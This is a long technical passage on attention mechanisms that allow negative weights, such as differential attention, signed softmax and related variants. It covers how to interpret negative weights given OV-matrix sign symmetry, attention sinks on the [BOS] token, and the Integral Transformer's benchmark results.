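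After a trillion training tokens, version 2 had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard transformer's. The models included one with about 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. These are interim figures from runs that were still in progress in January 2026, and they don't include results on downstream tasks.

### Use in large models

Few large models use differential attention. Motif Technologies' *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) describes the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model, Motif 2.6B, as one of a few isolated successes. It attributes the slow uptake to the method's use of half of the softmax maps for subtraction.

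The company's remedy lets several first maps share one second map. In models of about 0.9 billion parameters with 48 heads, using three first maps per second map improved the average benchmark score by 0.9% over the even split. Ratios of two to one and five to one did slightly worse than the even split, and eleven to one did 2% worse. This uneven pattern suggests that the differences between moderate ratios are mostly due to chance, but the results do show that a model can work with far fewer second maps.

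Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 64 first maps and 16 second maps. As in version 2, the model computes λ for each token through a sigmoid, and both kinds of map use the same keys and values. In a comparison at about 10 billion parameters, this attention reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2% fewer training tokens than the compressed form of standard attention on which it builds.

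In Motif 3, four signed maps subtract the same second map, so a token with a large entry in that second map is likely to turn negative in several of them at once. Four negative weights on a token are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence. Three out of every four layers also use a sliding window, so their rows cover only recent tokens. After the subtraction, a gate multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink what a token adds but can't reverse it.

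### Other ways to push a softmax map below zero

Centred attention subtracts a uniform map, which gives each of the *t* tokens in a row a weight of 1/*t*. This is equivalent to differential attention with a λ of 1 and a second map that is always uniform. In the worked example, the first map's row becomes 0.25, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. These weights sum to zero, and a negative weight only means that the token's softmax weight was below the row's average.

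*ZeroS* does the same subtraction, then splits the result into two parts. The first is proportional to how far a token's score lies above or below the row's average, and the second is the remainder. Each part sums to zero. The model multiplies each part by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the reading token. In the worked row, the first part is 0.25, 0.12, −0.05 and −0.32, and the second is 0.00, −0.07, −0.05 and 0.12. With gates of 0.2 and 0.8, adding the gated parts gives weights of 0.05, −0.03, −0.05 and 0.03. Token D has the lowest score in the row but gets a positive weight, while B has the second highest and gets a negative one. *ZeroS* then applies the cosine of an angle between token vectors, which can also be negative and so also affects the sign of the final weight.

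Quasi-attention, which Tay and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a second matrix instead of subtracting one. *Context-Guided BERT for Targeted Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wu and Ong, 2020) builds it into BERT to judge opinions on a particular topic, such as the price or safety of a neighbourhood. The model uses a sigmoid to compute the second matrix from the topic, so its entries lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies this matrix by a gate between −1 and 1 and adds the result to the softmax map. If a token has a softmax weight of 0.15, an entry of 0.6 in the second matrix and a gate of −0.4, its final weight is −0.09.

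The final weights can lie between −1 and 2. A sigmoid treats each entry separately, so the rows have no fixed sum, and in a long text the added matrix can easily outweigh the softmax map.

The added matrix brought only a modest gain. On SentiHood, a collection of comments about neighbourhoods, the F1 score for detecting which topics a comment covers was 88.6%, compared with 87.1% for a version that used the topic but kept ordinary softmax. Accuracy on the opinions was almost the same, at 93.8% with the matrix and 93.7% without it.

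*Self-Adjust Softmax* multiplies softmax weights by their scores to strengthen the training signal, which fades in ordinary softmax as weights approach 0 or 1. Its negative weights stay small when another score in the row is high, because the exponential shrinks faster than the negative score grows in magnitude. If the other three scores in a row are 2, 0.5 and 1, the fourth token's weight reaches its minimum of about −0.03 when its score is near −1, then rises towards zero as the score falls further.

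According to the paper, negative entries may cause unpredictable behaviour that is hard to interpret, and its default version removes them. That version first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. Scores of 2, −3, 0.5 and 1 become weights of 0.63, 0, 0.10 and 0.18. Most of the paper's experiments use this default, so they are weaker evidence for negative weights than a reader would expect from the simple formula.

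*Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subtraction but drops softmax. Each head computes two sets of scores and replaces every score below a threshold with zero. The threshold rises with the length of the text because longer texts contain more high scores that arise by chance. The head then multiplies the second set by a λ between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from the first. The rows have no fixed sum, and a weight can be negative only if the token passed the threshold in the second set.

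Huang and colleagues report that more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero. In ordinary differential attention, a weight near zero can result from subtracting two large, nearly equal amounts. Here an exact zero nearly always means that the token fell below the threshold in both sets, so a reader can again take it to mean that the head did not use the token.

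## What does a negative weight say about the token that receives it?

The obvious reading of a signed attention map is that the head uses tokens with positive weights and suppresses tokens with negative weights. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, read one of their maps in much this way. They trained a differential transformer and gave it a sentence about two people in which John was the wrong answer. The map had a negative weight on *John*, which they took to mean that John was irrelevant.

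Their example comes from indirect object identification, a task that researchers often use to study attention heads. The model reads a prompt that names two people and then repeats one of the names, such as *After Mary and John had lunch, John handed the keys to*, and should continue with *Mary*. To do this reliably, it must use the fact that John appears twice, so *John* is relevant to the prediction.

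Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured how much the prediction of Pythia 160M, a small language model with softmax attention, depends on the second *John*. In three of the model's layers, they replaced the vector at that position with random numbers of the same overall size. They then compared the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Before the change, the right name's logit was on average 3.79 higher than the wrong name's. Afterwards it was 0.34 lower.

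Kong and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that negative weights mark irrelevant tokens. They correlated the weights in their differential model with those in a Llama-type softmax model, layer by layer, and found a much closer match when they ignored the signs. This suggests that large negative weights fall on tokens that a softmax model would also attend to. If they fell on tokens to which a softmax model gives little weight, ignoring the signs should have made the match worse.

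Suppression is a better guess than irrelevance, but the sign of the weight does not establish that either.

### The weight is only one of two signs

A head multiplies each token's vector by the OV matrix and then by the attention weight, so the token's effect depends on both. Suppose that attending to *John* with a weight of 1 would raise the logit of *John* by 2. A weight of −0.3 lowers that logit by 0.6. If the OV matrix reverses the vector, so that a weight of 1 would lower the logit by 2, a weight of −0.3 raises it by 0.6.

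| Weight on *John* | Effect of the OV matrix at a weight of 1 | Change in the logit of *John* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| −0.3 | +2 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| −0.3 | −2 | +0.6 |

The obvious reading is right when the OV matrix copies and wrong when it reverses.

Many OV matrices do neither. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. If such a head had a negative weight on *Mary*, it might make *she* less likely and *he* more likely while hardly affecting *Mary* itself. It would then be wrong to call the token "suppressed", even though the head subtracts the token's vector.

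### Softmax heads already suppress tokens

Reversing OV matrices are common enough in softmax models that researchers have studied several in detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, solves the task with the two names. They used path patching, which tests one route through the network at a time. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced one head's direct effect on the output with its effect from a run on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name dropped, the head had been helping.

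Three heads near the end of the network helped a great deal, and two had a strong harmful effect. The helpful heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name and copied it. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time. The harmful heads also attended to names, but lowered the logits of the names they attended to. With their sign flipped, these heads' OV matrices passed the same test 98% of the time.

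All five heads have only positive weights. Someone who looked at the maps alone would probably conclude that they do the same job.

Other heads in GPT-2 small suppress *John* less directly. They attend to the second *John* with positive weights, and their output changes the queries of the copying heads, which then attend less to *John*. Discovering this requires tracing how one head's output affects another head's attention map.

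*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what one of the two harmful heads does in ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, this head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After *All's fair in love and*, for example, it can lower the logit of *love*, which leaves more probability for *war*. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head's OV matrix lowers most when the head attends to that token. A version of the head restricted to suppressing words in this way kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

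In this head, a large positive weight on a word usually means that the head is making the model less likely to predict that word. This suppression improves the model's predictions on average, so the head is useful elsewhere even though it looks harmful in the task with two names.

The pattern also occurs in larger models. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) identifies one head in *Llama-2* as the most important for suppressing a word that the prompt forbids. This head puts an average of 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word, and its OV matrix lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. But another head plays no part in the suppression, even though it attends to the forbidden word more strongly than one of the suppressing heads does and has a more suppressive OV matrix. A head's attention weight and OV matrix together show the direction of its direct effect, but not whether that effect matters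 for the model's answer.

Heads with opposite effects on the same name can develop at different times in a single model. Early in training, Pythia 160M picked the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, worse than chance. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from other prompts raised the model's preference for the right name by 0.80 logits. Later, another head began to attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Because the model uses softmax attention, the weights on the repeated name were positive in both the copying heads and the suppressing head.

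### Every signed softmax head has a mirror image

With signed softmax, a head can suppress a token by using a negative weight with an OV matrix that copies, or a positive weight with one that reverses. Training can produce either, because negating both the head's query matrix and its output matrix flips the sign of every weight in its map without changing its output.

$$W_Q \to -W_Q \;\Rightarrow\; s_{ij} \to -s_{ij} \;\Rightarrow\; a_{ij} \to -a_{ij} \;\Rightarrow\; o_i \to -o_i, \qquad (-W_O)(-o_i) = W_O\,o_i$$

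Negating the queries negates every score in the row. Signed softmax computes the size of each weight from the absolute score, so the weights keep their sizes but change sign. The weighted sum of the values therefore changes sign too, and the negated output matrix changes it back. This follows exactly from the formula, though it is not an experimental result. It also holds for the models of Lv and colleagues, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, because rotating a negated vector gives the negative of the rotated vector.

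Softmax has no such symmetry. Negating the queries of a softmax head would turn its ranking of the tokens upside down.

In the row of four tokens with the scores 2, −3, 0.5 and 1, the weights were 0.23, −0.63, 0.05 and 0.09. The mirror image represents the same computation with the weights −0.23, 0.63, −0.05 and −0.09. A reader of the original map would say that the head suppresses token B, while a reader of the mirrored map would say that it relies mainly on B.

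We can flip each head independently of the others. The 141-million-parameter Cog model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and all but the first and last layers use signed softmax, which gives it 120 signed heads. So 2^120, or about 10^36, sets of parameters make exactly the same predictions but have different signs in their maps.

Nothing in ordinary training favours one set of signs over another. Networks usually start from random parameters that are as likely to be negative as positive. If one head starts as the mirror image of another, each training step preserves the mirroring, so the trained heads are mirror images too. Which set of signs appears in a finished map is therefore a matter of chance.

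The flip preserves some information. Tokens A and B have opposite signs in both versions of the row, so the head does treat them in opposite ways. Signs can also be compared across rows and texts, because the flip changes all of a head's weights at once. If a head has a positive weight on *John* in one sentence and a negative weight in another, its treatment of *John* has changed, provided that the vectors of the two *John* tokens are similar. But the signs of two different heads are not comparable, which is also a problem when averaging maps across heads.

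The last-layer heads with only negative weights, for example, seem to suppress everything they attend to, although they are equivalent to ordinary softmax heads.

A reader can interpret the sign of an attention weight only together with the head's OV matrix, because negating both leaves their product unchanged. For example, a head with a negative weight on *John* and an OV matrix that copies *John* lowers the logit for *John*. The same head with a positive weight and a negated OV matrix has the same effect, and training could produce either version.

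### In differential attention, λ largely fixes the sign

As the case of a λ above 1 showed, swapping a differential head's two maps reverses the signs of the weights and keeps their proportions only if 1/λ replaces λ. In the worked row for differential attention, λ was 0.8 and the weights were −0.06, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.01. Swapping the maps and setting λ to 1.25 gives about 0.08, −0.28, −0.04 and −0.01. Each weight changes sign and grows in magnitude by a factor of 1.25. In the original design, the normalisation cancels the change in scale and a negated output matrix cancels the change in sign.

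So the original design has a mirror image, but it is harder to reach than in signed softmax. All heads in a layer share one λ in *Differential Transformer*, so a single head cannot flip unless the whole layer does. Every layer's λ also starts below 1, while its mirror image is above 1. A layer whose λ starts at 0.2 would have its mirror image at 5, and one that starts at 0.8 would have it at 1.25. Unlike in signed softmax, the choice between the two versions therefore does not depend on random starting parameters.

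Training could still carry λ past 1. *Differential Backpack Language Models* gives some idea of how likely this is. With 16 senses per word, λ started at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and ended at an average of 0.66 to 0.75 after 8,000 steps. In a longer run, it climbed from 0.5 to 0.85 and was still rising. With only four senses, the average went slightly above 1. None of these runs began with λ above 1, so they do not show whether it would have stayed there. The Backpack also uses differential attention to combine word senses rather than inside its transformer layers, where it may behave differently.

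The mirror image isn't possible in version 2. Ye and colleagues compute λ with a sigmoid, which keeps it below 1, so the mirrored head can't have the 1/λ it needs. Even without that limit, λ varies from token to token and the head's output is no longer normalised, so the mirrored head would need a different correction in each row, which a fixed output matrix can't provide.

When λ is below 1, the positive weights in a row always outweigh the negative ones. A negative weight therefore means that the head treats the token in the opposite way from the tokens that make up most of the row's total. It does not show whether the head lowers the token's logit, because if the OV matrix reverses its input, the head lowers the logits of tokens with positive weights and raises the logits of those with negative weights.

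### The heads in the Cog Attention study

Lv and colleagues used the task with the two names to support their claim that signed softmax makes individual heads more flexible. They gave the same 100 prompts to their two 141-million-parameter models, one with softmax and one with signed softmax. They then used path patching to pick an especially influential head from each model. Both heads were in layer 9 and worked by eliminating the repeated name.

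| | Softmax head | Signed softmax head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the repeated name | large and positive | negative |
| Weight on the right name | positive but smaller | close to zero |
| Correlation between weight and output | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Eigenvalue positivity of the OV matrix | −0.95 | 0.78 |

The correlation compares a name's weight with how strongly the head's output points toward that name's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents it). Eigenvalue positivity, which Lv and colleagues took from Elhage and colleagues, runs from −1 to 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If the eigenvalue is negative, the matrix also reverses the vector. A positivity near 1 therefore suggests that an OV matrix copies what it reads, and a value near −1 suggests that it writes the opposite.

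According to Lv and colleagues, the softmax head's OV matrix deletes whatever the head attends to, and since no weight can be negative, it also deletes some of the right name. They argue that the signed head avoids this problem because it can delete through the sign of the weight, which leaves the OV matrix free to refine the information. Their evidence is that 0.78 is smaller in absolute value than 0.95, and that a correlation of 0.13 is close to zero.

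A simpler reading is that the two heads are near mirror images. The signed head's eigenvalue positivity is 0.78, which is much nearer to 1 (copying) than to 0 (refinement) on the scale Lv and colleagues give. A copying matrix with a negative weight deletes a name just as a reversing matrix with a positive weight does. Flipping both signs in the signed head makes its weight on the repeated name positive and its eigenvalue positivity −0.78, so that it looks very much like the softmax head.

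Elhage and colleagues consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads. They also expect a random matrix to have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. Such a matrix would have a positivity near 0, so even a value near 0 would be weak evidence that a matrix refines anything.

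The correlations do not separate the two readings. A copying matrix should produce a positive correlation between weight and output and a reversing matrix a negative one, and the table shows this pattern. But with 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.2 (or 0.14 if each of the two names counts as a separate observation), so the value for the signed head could be zero, and the difference in size between 0.21 and 0.13 could easily be chance. Both correlations are also much weaker than those Wang and colleagues found for the copying heads in GPT-2 small, which were above 0.81. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Wang and colleagues compared a head's output with the vectors that determine the logits, which can differ from the embeddings.

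The weak correlation is also questionable evidence for Lv and colleagues' claim that the signed head hardly eliminates the right name. They plotted the weights on both names, and a weak correlation across both would equally suggest that the head hardly eliminates the repeated name, which is the one it is supposed to eliminate.

A signed head would differ in effect from a softmax head if it gave the correct name a positive weight and the repeated name a negative weight in the same row. Suppose *John* is the repeated name, *Mary* is the correct one, and each name's vector affects only its own logit, by 1 per unit of weight. A softmax head with a reversing OV matrix and weights of 0.7 on *John* and 0.2 on *Mary* lowers both logits, but improves *Mary*'s by 0.5 relative to *John*'s. A signed head with a copying matrix and weights of −0.7 and −0.2 has the same effect. If the signed head's weights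 are instead −0.7 and 0.2, it lowers *John* and raises *Mary*, so the improvement grows to 0.9. A single softmax head with a fixed OV matrix can't raise one name and lower the other if the matrix acts on both names' vectors in the same way.

Lv and colleagues describe the signed head's weights on the right name as minimal and allow that some may be negative. They argue that a negative weight would not remove the name, because the OV matrix's function is not to delete. But if the matrix mostly copies, a negative weight would suppress the right name too. The study therefore gives little evidence that this head uses the one ability that softmax lacks. Other signed heads may well use it, since the study gives detailed figures for only one head from each of two small models.

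### Weights near zero can hide a cancellation

In differential attention, a token can have a weight near zero because two large amounts cancel or because it has almost no weight in either softmax map. These cases look the same in the signed map but different in the softmax maps.

| Token | First map | Second map | Net weight at λ = 0.8 | First map + 0.8 × second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
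| Y | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0016 |

Both tokens have a net weight of zero, but they respond differently when the input changes. If X's score in the first map rises by 0.5, its entry there goes from 0.40 to 0.52 and its net weight becomes 0.12. The same rise for Y gives a net weight of only 0.0005. X is more sensitive because its net weight of zero comes from two large entries cancelling. Adding the two entries instead of subtracting them, as in the last column, is a simple way to tell such tokens apart.

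Kong and colleagues compared the two softmax maps in their differential model and found them similar overall, with much more overlap for ordinary tokens than for the 5% with the highest attention. This fits the idea that subtraction mostly cancels what the two maps share, so many weights near zero probably result from cancellation. But the overlap does not show how much weight cancels on each token. In a long text, most tokens outside the top 5% have small entries in both maps, and cases as extreme as X may be rare.

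Signed weights can also cause the opposite mistake, where a reader overestimates what a head passes on. If a name occurs twice and the two tokens have similar value vectors, weights of 0.3 and −0.3 make their contributions nearly cancel. The map shows two strong cells, but the head passes on hardly any information about the name. A softmax head cannot produce this pattern because its weights are all positive. With signed weights, a reader has to compare the value vectors before treating two strong cells as two contributions.

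## How often do special tokens receive negative weights, and does the model lose by it?

Softmax models put a lot of attention on [BOS], the token that marks the start of a text. In signed models, many of the weights on [BOS] are negative, and Kobyzev and colleagues suspect that these models are discarding something useful. Whether they are depends on how many negative weights to expect by chance and on what [BOS] does for a model.

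### The count for [BOS]

Kobyzev and colleagues trained one model with signed softmax and one with differential attention, each with 125 million parameters, 20 layers and 8 heads per layer. They ran both on 1,600 texts, 200 from each of eight benchmarks. For every token, they computed the percentage of heads that had a negative weight on [BOS], then averaged these percentages. The average over all layers was 50% for signed softmax and 41% for differential attention. In most layers, the average was above 20% for both models.

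The paper's main text calls these figures a share of attention weights, and its appendix calls them a share of heads. If every token counts equally, the two are the same number, because each head has exactly one weight on [BOS] per reading token. But the two descriptions suggest different patterns, and the average does not distinguish them. A share of 50% could mean that four of the eight heads always subtract [BOS], or that every head subtracts it for half of the tokens.

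The count probably comes from models with the signed design in every layer, although the paper's main models keep softmax in the lower half of their layers. If half the layers used softmax, the average could reach 50% only if every weight on [BOS] in the other half were negative.

The count also leaves out the size of the weights, so a weight of −0.001 counts as much as one of −0.5. If a head gave [BOS] a weight of 0.6 for half of the tokens and −0.01 for the rest, the count would be 50%, but the average weight would be 0.295. Kobyzev and colleagues plot the last-layer weights on [BOS] for their larger differential model, which has 1.2 billion parameters. They note that these weights can fall below zero but don't report how many do.

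There is also no rate for ordinary tokens, so it is hard to say whether 41% is high. The nearest comparison comes from Kong and colleagues, who plotted the proportion and average size of negative weights in their 0.4-billion-parameter differential model. They found negative weights on a substantial fraction of all context tokens, and the relative size of these weights generally grew in higher layers. So [BOS] is not unusual in having negative weights. But their plot pools all tokens, and their model had different training data, so we can't tell from it whether [BOS] receives negative weights more often than ordinary tokens do.

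### Signed softmax should give 50% for any token

With signed softmax, the expected share of negative weights is 50% for [BOS], just as it is for a comma or a noun. This baseline follows from symmetry and needs no experiment. If a head has negative weights on [BOS] for 30% of tokens, its mirror image, which makes the same predictions with every sign reversed, has them for 70%. Training is equally likely to produce either version if the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) treats positive and negative numbers alike, as AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, does.

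This is inferred from the formula rather than measured, but it is precise enough to compare with the count. The model has 160 heads. If each head kept one sign on [BOS], the signs would behave like 160 coin tosses, and the negative share would typically be within about 4 percentage points of 50%. Heads whose signs varied would bring it closer to 50%. In a single layer of eight heads, the chance that no more than one head is negative is 9 in 256, or 3.5%, so nearly every layer should have a negative share above 20%. The published figures for signed softmax match this pattern.

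Kobyzev and colleagues conclude from the count that both designs "aggressively eliminate attention to [BOS]". For signed softmax, the 50% figure does not support that conclusion, since it would also appear in a model that relied heavily on [BOS]. A more informative measure would have to stay the same when a head flips sign. One candidate is how often the weight on [BOS] and the row sum have opposite signs, because a flip reverses both.

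### The 41% for differential attention

This argument does not apply to differential attention, because a λ below 1 largely determines which sign goes with which role. Assuming λ stayed below 1, the 41% means that the second map quite often gives [BOS] clearly more weight than the first.

That could be equally true of ordinary tokens. Suppose that the two maps have no systematic preference, so that a token's entry is larger in the second map half of the time. At a λ of 0.8, a weight is negative only when the second entry exceeds the first by more than 25%, which happens somewhat less than half of the time. If the two entries typically differ by a factor of 2.7 in either direction (one standard deviation of a log-normal distribution), 41% of weights are negative for any token. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a figure of about 40% can easily arise without any special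 treatment of [BOS].

Many weights in a row can be negative even though their total is limited. In a row of 100 tokens, the first map might put nearly all its weight on one token while the second spreads its weight evenly. The other 99 tokens would then have small negative weights. If most tokens had negative weights in this way, a rate of 41% for [BOS] would be low.

### Is attention to special tokens noise?

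The designers of differential attention regard attention to irrelevant tokens as noise that the subtraction should cancel. Huang and colleagues take a similar view and blame the fixed row sum of softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also describes sinks as a store for surplus attention. They act like a fixed bias on one token's key, and they appear even in small models after enough training on enough data.

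However, Kobyzev and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models got worse when a memory-saving method dropped the special tokens. They also cite experiments in which language and vision models improved when their designers added more such tokens. These results suggest that sinks are useful, and the most common proposal is that they let an attention head do nothing.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turned that proposal into a theorem about a small artificial task. One token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding [BOS], and at every other position it must output zero. The theorem states that a single-layer softmax model can get the error close to zero only by putting almost all its attention on [BOS] at every position except the trigger.

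If the head put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But those same vectors have to carry the tokens' content when the trigger comes. The weight therefore has to go to a token whose value is never needed, which in this task is [BOS]. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer.

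Real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to [BOS]. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Ran-Milo also proves that a head can solve the task with no attention on [BOS] if it replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force each row of weights to sum to one, so the theorem does not show that every model needs sinks. This held in trained models, where the ReLU versions kept their accuracy and formed no sinks.

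### Some sinks carry information

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. One kind has a very short value vector, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The other has a value vector of ordinary length and passes the same information to many tokens at once. Both appear as a dark vertical stripe in the attention map. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length.

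Interventions on the model tested the distinction between sinks with short value vectors and sinks that pass on information. Setting a short value vector to zero hardly changed the output, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector was disruptive. Removing the contribution of sinks that pass on information did affect the output.

In language models, the value vector of the first token seems to matter even when it is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far each token's weighted value vector points in the direction of the output it helps to form. A token can contribute negatively on this measure even though its softmax weight is positive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, whereas the other tokens' vectors tend to agree, with a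 cosine of about 0.2. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.)

A positive weight on the sink can therefore cancel part of what the other tokens add. Suppose each token's value were a single number, −0.3 for the sink and 1 for every other token. A weight of 0.77 on the sink and a total of 0.23 on the rest would give an output of almost zero, while a weight of 1 on the sink would give −0.3. Cunningham and Muça Cirone likewise found that the output in the model was often smallest when the sink had much less than all of the attention. They suggest that the sink cancels a drift caused by many small weights on tokens with similar values.

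One experiment tested whether the first token's value vector matters by shrinking it towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. If this attention sink only absorbed surplus attention, perplexity should have barely changed.

This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses its sink, but it learned to do so during training, and a model trained without a sink might do equally well. Some models do not seem to need their sinks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), interventions on an image generator's sinks did not reduce image quality. That model's sinks were rarely at the first position, and it does not generate text from left to right, so the result may not apply to [BOS] in a language model.

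The attention weight on a sink is also a poor measure of how much the sink contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in the contributions of later tokens, but only 8% for the first token. For that token, the length and direction of the value vector explained 73%. A count of signs on [BOS] therefore covers the token whose attention weight is least informative, at least in this softmax model.

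### A sink can have a negative weight

If the value vector of [BOS] is close to zero, the sign of its weight makes almost no difference, because a weight of −0.9 adds as little to the head's output as a weight of 0.9. A signed softmax head can then use [BOS] as a sink with a weight of either sign, and a count of negative weights would include half of these ordinary sinks.

Signed softmax probably still needs such a token. Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends to any rule under which the weights in a row add up to at least some positive amount and inserting another token never raises an existing weight. Signed softmax meets neither condition as stated, since its row sum can be zero or negative. But its absolute weights always add up to one, and inserting a token only makes the existing ones smaller, so the proof appears to work with absolute weights instead. If it does, a signed softmax head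 that solves the task must put almost all of its absolute weight on [BOS], with either sign. This extends Ran-Milo's argument, and nobody has reported training such a head on the task.

Huang and colleagues define a measure of attention sinks that works for signed maps. They divide the absolute weight on a token by the total absolute weight in the row, average this share over the reading tokens, and divide the average by the share the token would have if the weight were spread evenly. If [BOS] always has half of the absolute weight in rows of 100 tokens, the ratio is 50, whatever the signs. A measure like this could show whether signed softmax reduced the Cog model's use of [BOS].

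The sign matters more if the value vector carries information. With the value vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a negative weight on the first token would reinforce the other tokens, whereas a positive weight opposes them. But a signed model learns its own value vectors along with its weights. It can oppose the other tokens with a positive weight on a value vector that points against theirs, or with a negative weight on one that points the same way. A negative weight on [BOS] could therefore perform the function that the model is supposed to have lost.

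### Heads that can do nothing without a sink

Differential attention leaves less surplus weight for a sink because each row sums to 1 − λ. At a λ of 0.8, a head can cancel the two maps on every ordinary token and leave a weight of just 0.2 on [BOS]. In version 2 of the Differential Transformer, a head can shrink that remainder almost to zero, which is why Ye and colleagues think the design can help eliminate attention sinks.

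Their reply to the worry about [BOS] fits version 2 better than the models that Kobyzev and colleagues counted, which used the original design. The original design normalises each head's output, which makes a short value vector long again and so undermines the usual way for a head to do nothing. Switching off such a head would require an output matrix that removes the direction of [BOS]'s value vector, or some similar arrangement. So one cannot assume that [BOS] has the same function in the original design as in a softmax model.

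A head can also output nothing with only positive weights, and Ye and colleagues list several methods for this. One adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If a row has three scores of −3, their exponentials sum to about 0.15, and dividing by 1.15 gives a row sum of 0.13 instead of 1. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss replaces the 1 with a learned number for each head. Another method multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1.

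Gates replace only some of the functions of sinks. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to image models, the sinks with negligible value vectors disappeared, but sinks that pass on information became more common. Giving the model a separate route for shared information made these less common again. If language models behave similarly, a model whose heads can output nothing without a sink would still use [BOS] to pass on shared information.

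### The Integral Transformer

Kobyzev and colleagues designed the Integral Transformer to reduce attention to special tokens without making it negative. They treat each query-key score as a noisy signal, so each head computes several sets of scores, averages them, and applies softmax to the average.

To keep the model the same size, they divide each head's query and key vectors among the sets. In the 125M model, an ordinary head has vectors of 96 entries. With eight sets, each set has 12. This detail matters, because a dot product is just a sum over entries. The eight short dot products add up to one ordinary dot product, so their average is that dot product divided by eight. With the usual scaling, it comes to

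$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s=1}^{8}\frac{q^{(s)}\cdot k^{(s)}}{\sqrt{12}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{8}}\cdot\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{96}}$$

where q and k are the full vectors, and q^(s) and k^(s) are their eight pieces. The right-hand side is the score of an ordinary softmax head, divided by about 2.8. A softmax head could produce the same weights by making its queries 2.8 times shorter.

The Integral Transformer's formulas imply that it can compute nothing that softmax attention cannot. It starts training with flatter attention maps, which could well affect what it learns. It may also encode positions differently, since Llama-type models rotate pairs of entries at different speeds, and rotating each short vector separately would change the set of speeds. Either difference might improve a model. Averaging out noise is a less convincing explanation for any improvement, because an ordinary dot product already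 adds up the same pieces.

Averaging after softmax would be a real change, and Kobyzev and colleagues tried that too. With two sets of scores in every layer, the model that averaged softmax maps reached 35.5% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.6% for the model that averaged the scores first. They expected a drop because averaging softmax maps flattens the weights. But the weaker model scored close to chance on several tasks, which suggests that its training went badly wrong.

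### Do the benchmarks show a loss?

The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks, with the new designs in the top half of the layers and softmax in the bottom half. The middle column excludes BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions.

| Design | 125M parameters | 125M without BoolQ | 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.8 | 37.4 | 47.2 |
| Signed softmax | 40.3 | 37.4 | not trained |
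| Differential attention | 40.5 | 37.3 | 47.6 |
| Integral Transformer | 41.2 | 38.1 | 48.9 |

Neither signed design does worse than softmax, so any disadvantage is only relative to the Integral Transformer. The small gains over softmax are also doubtful. At 125M parameters, they come entirely from BoolQ, where the softmax model did worse than always answering yes would have. At 1.2B, more than half of differential attention's gain comes from MMLU, where it scored 25.0%, softmax scored 23.1%, and guessing gives 25%.

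The signed designs lead softmax by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is about the size of the error from using a limited number of questions. Huang and colleagues list the sizes of six of the eight benchmarks, and the smallest of these, OpenBookQA, has 500 test questions. A score of 26% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The standard error is roughly 0.4 points for the average over all eight benchmarks and up to 0.6 points for the difference between two models' averages, though it is smaller if the models tend to get the same questions right.

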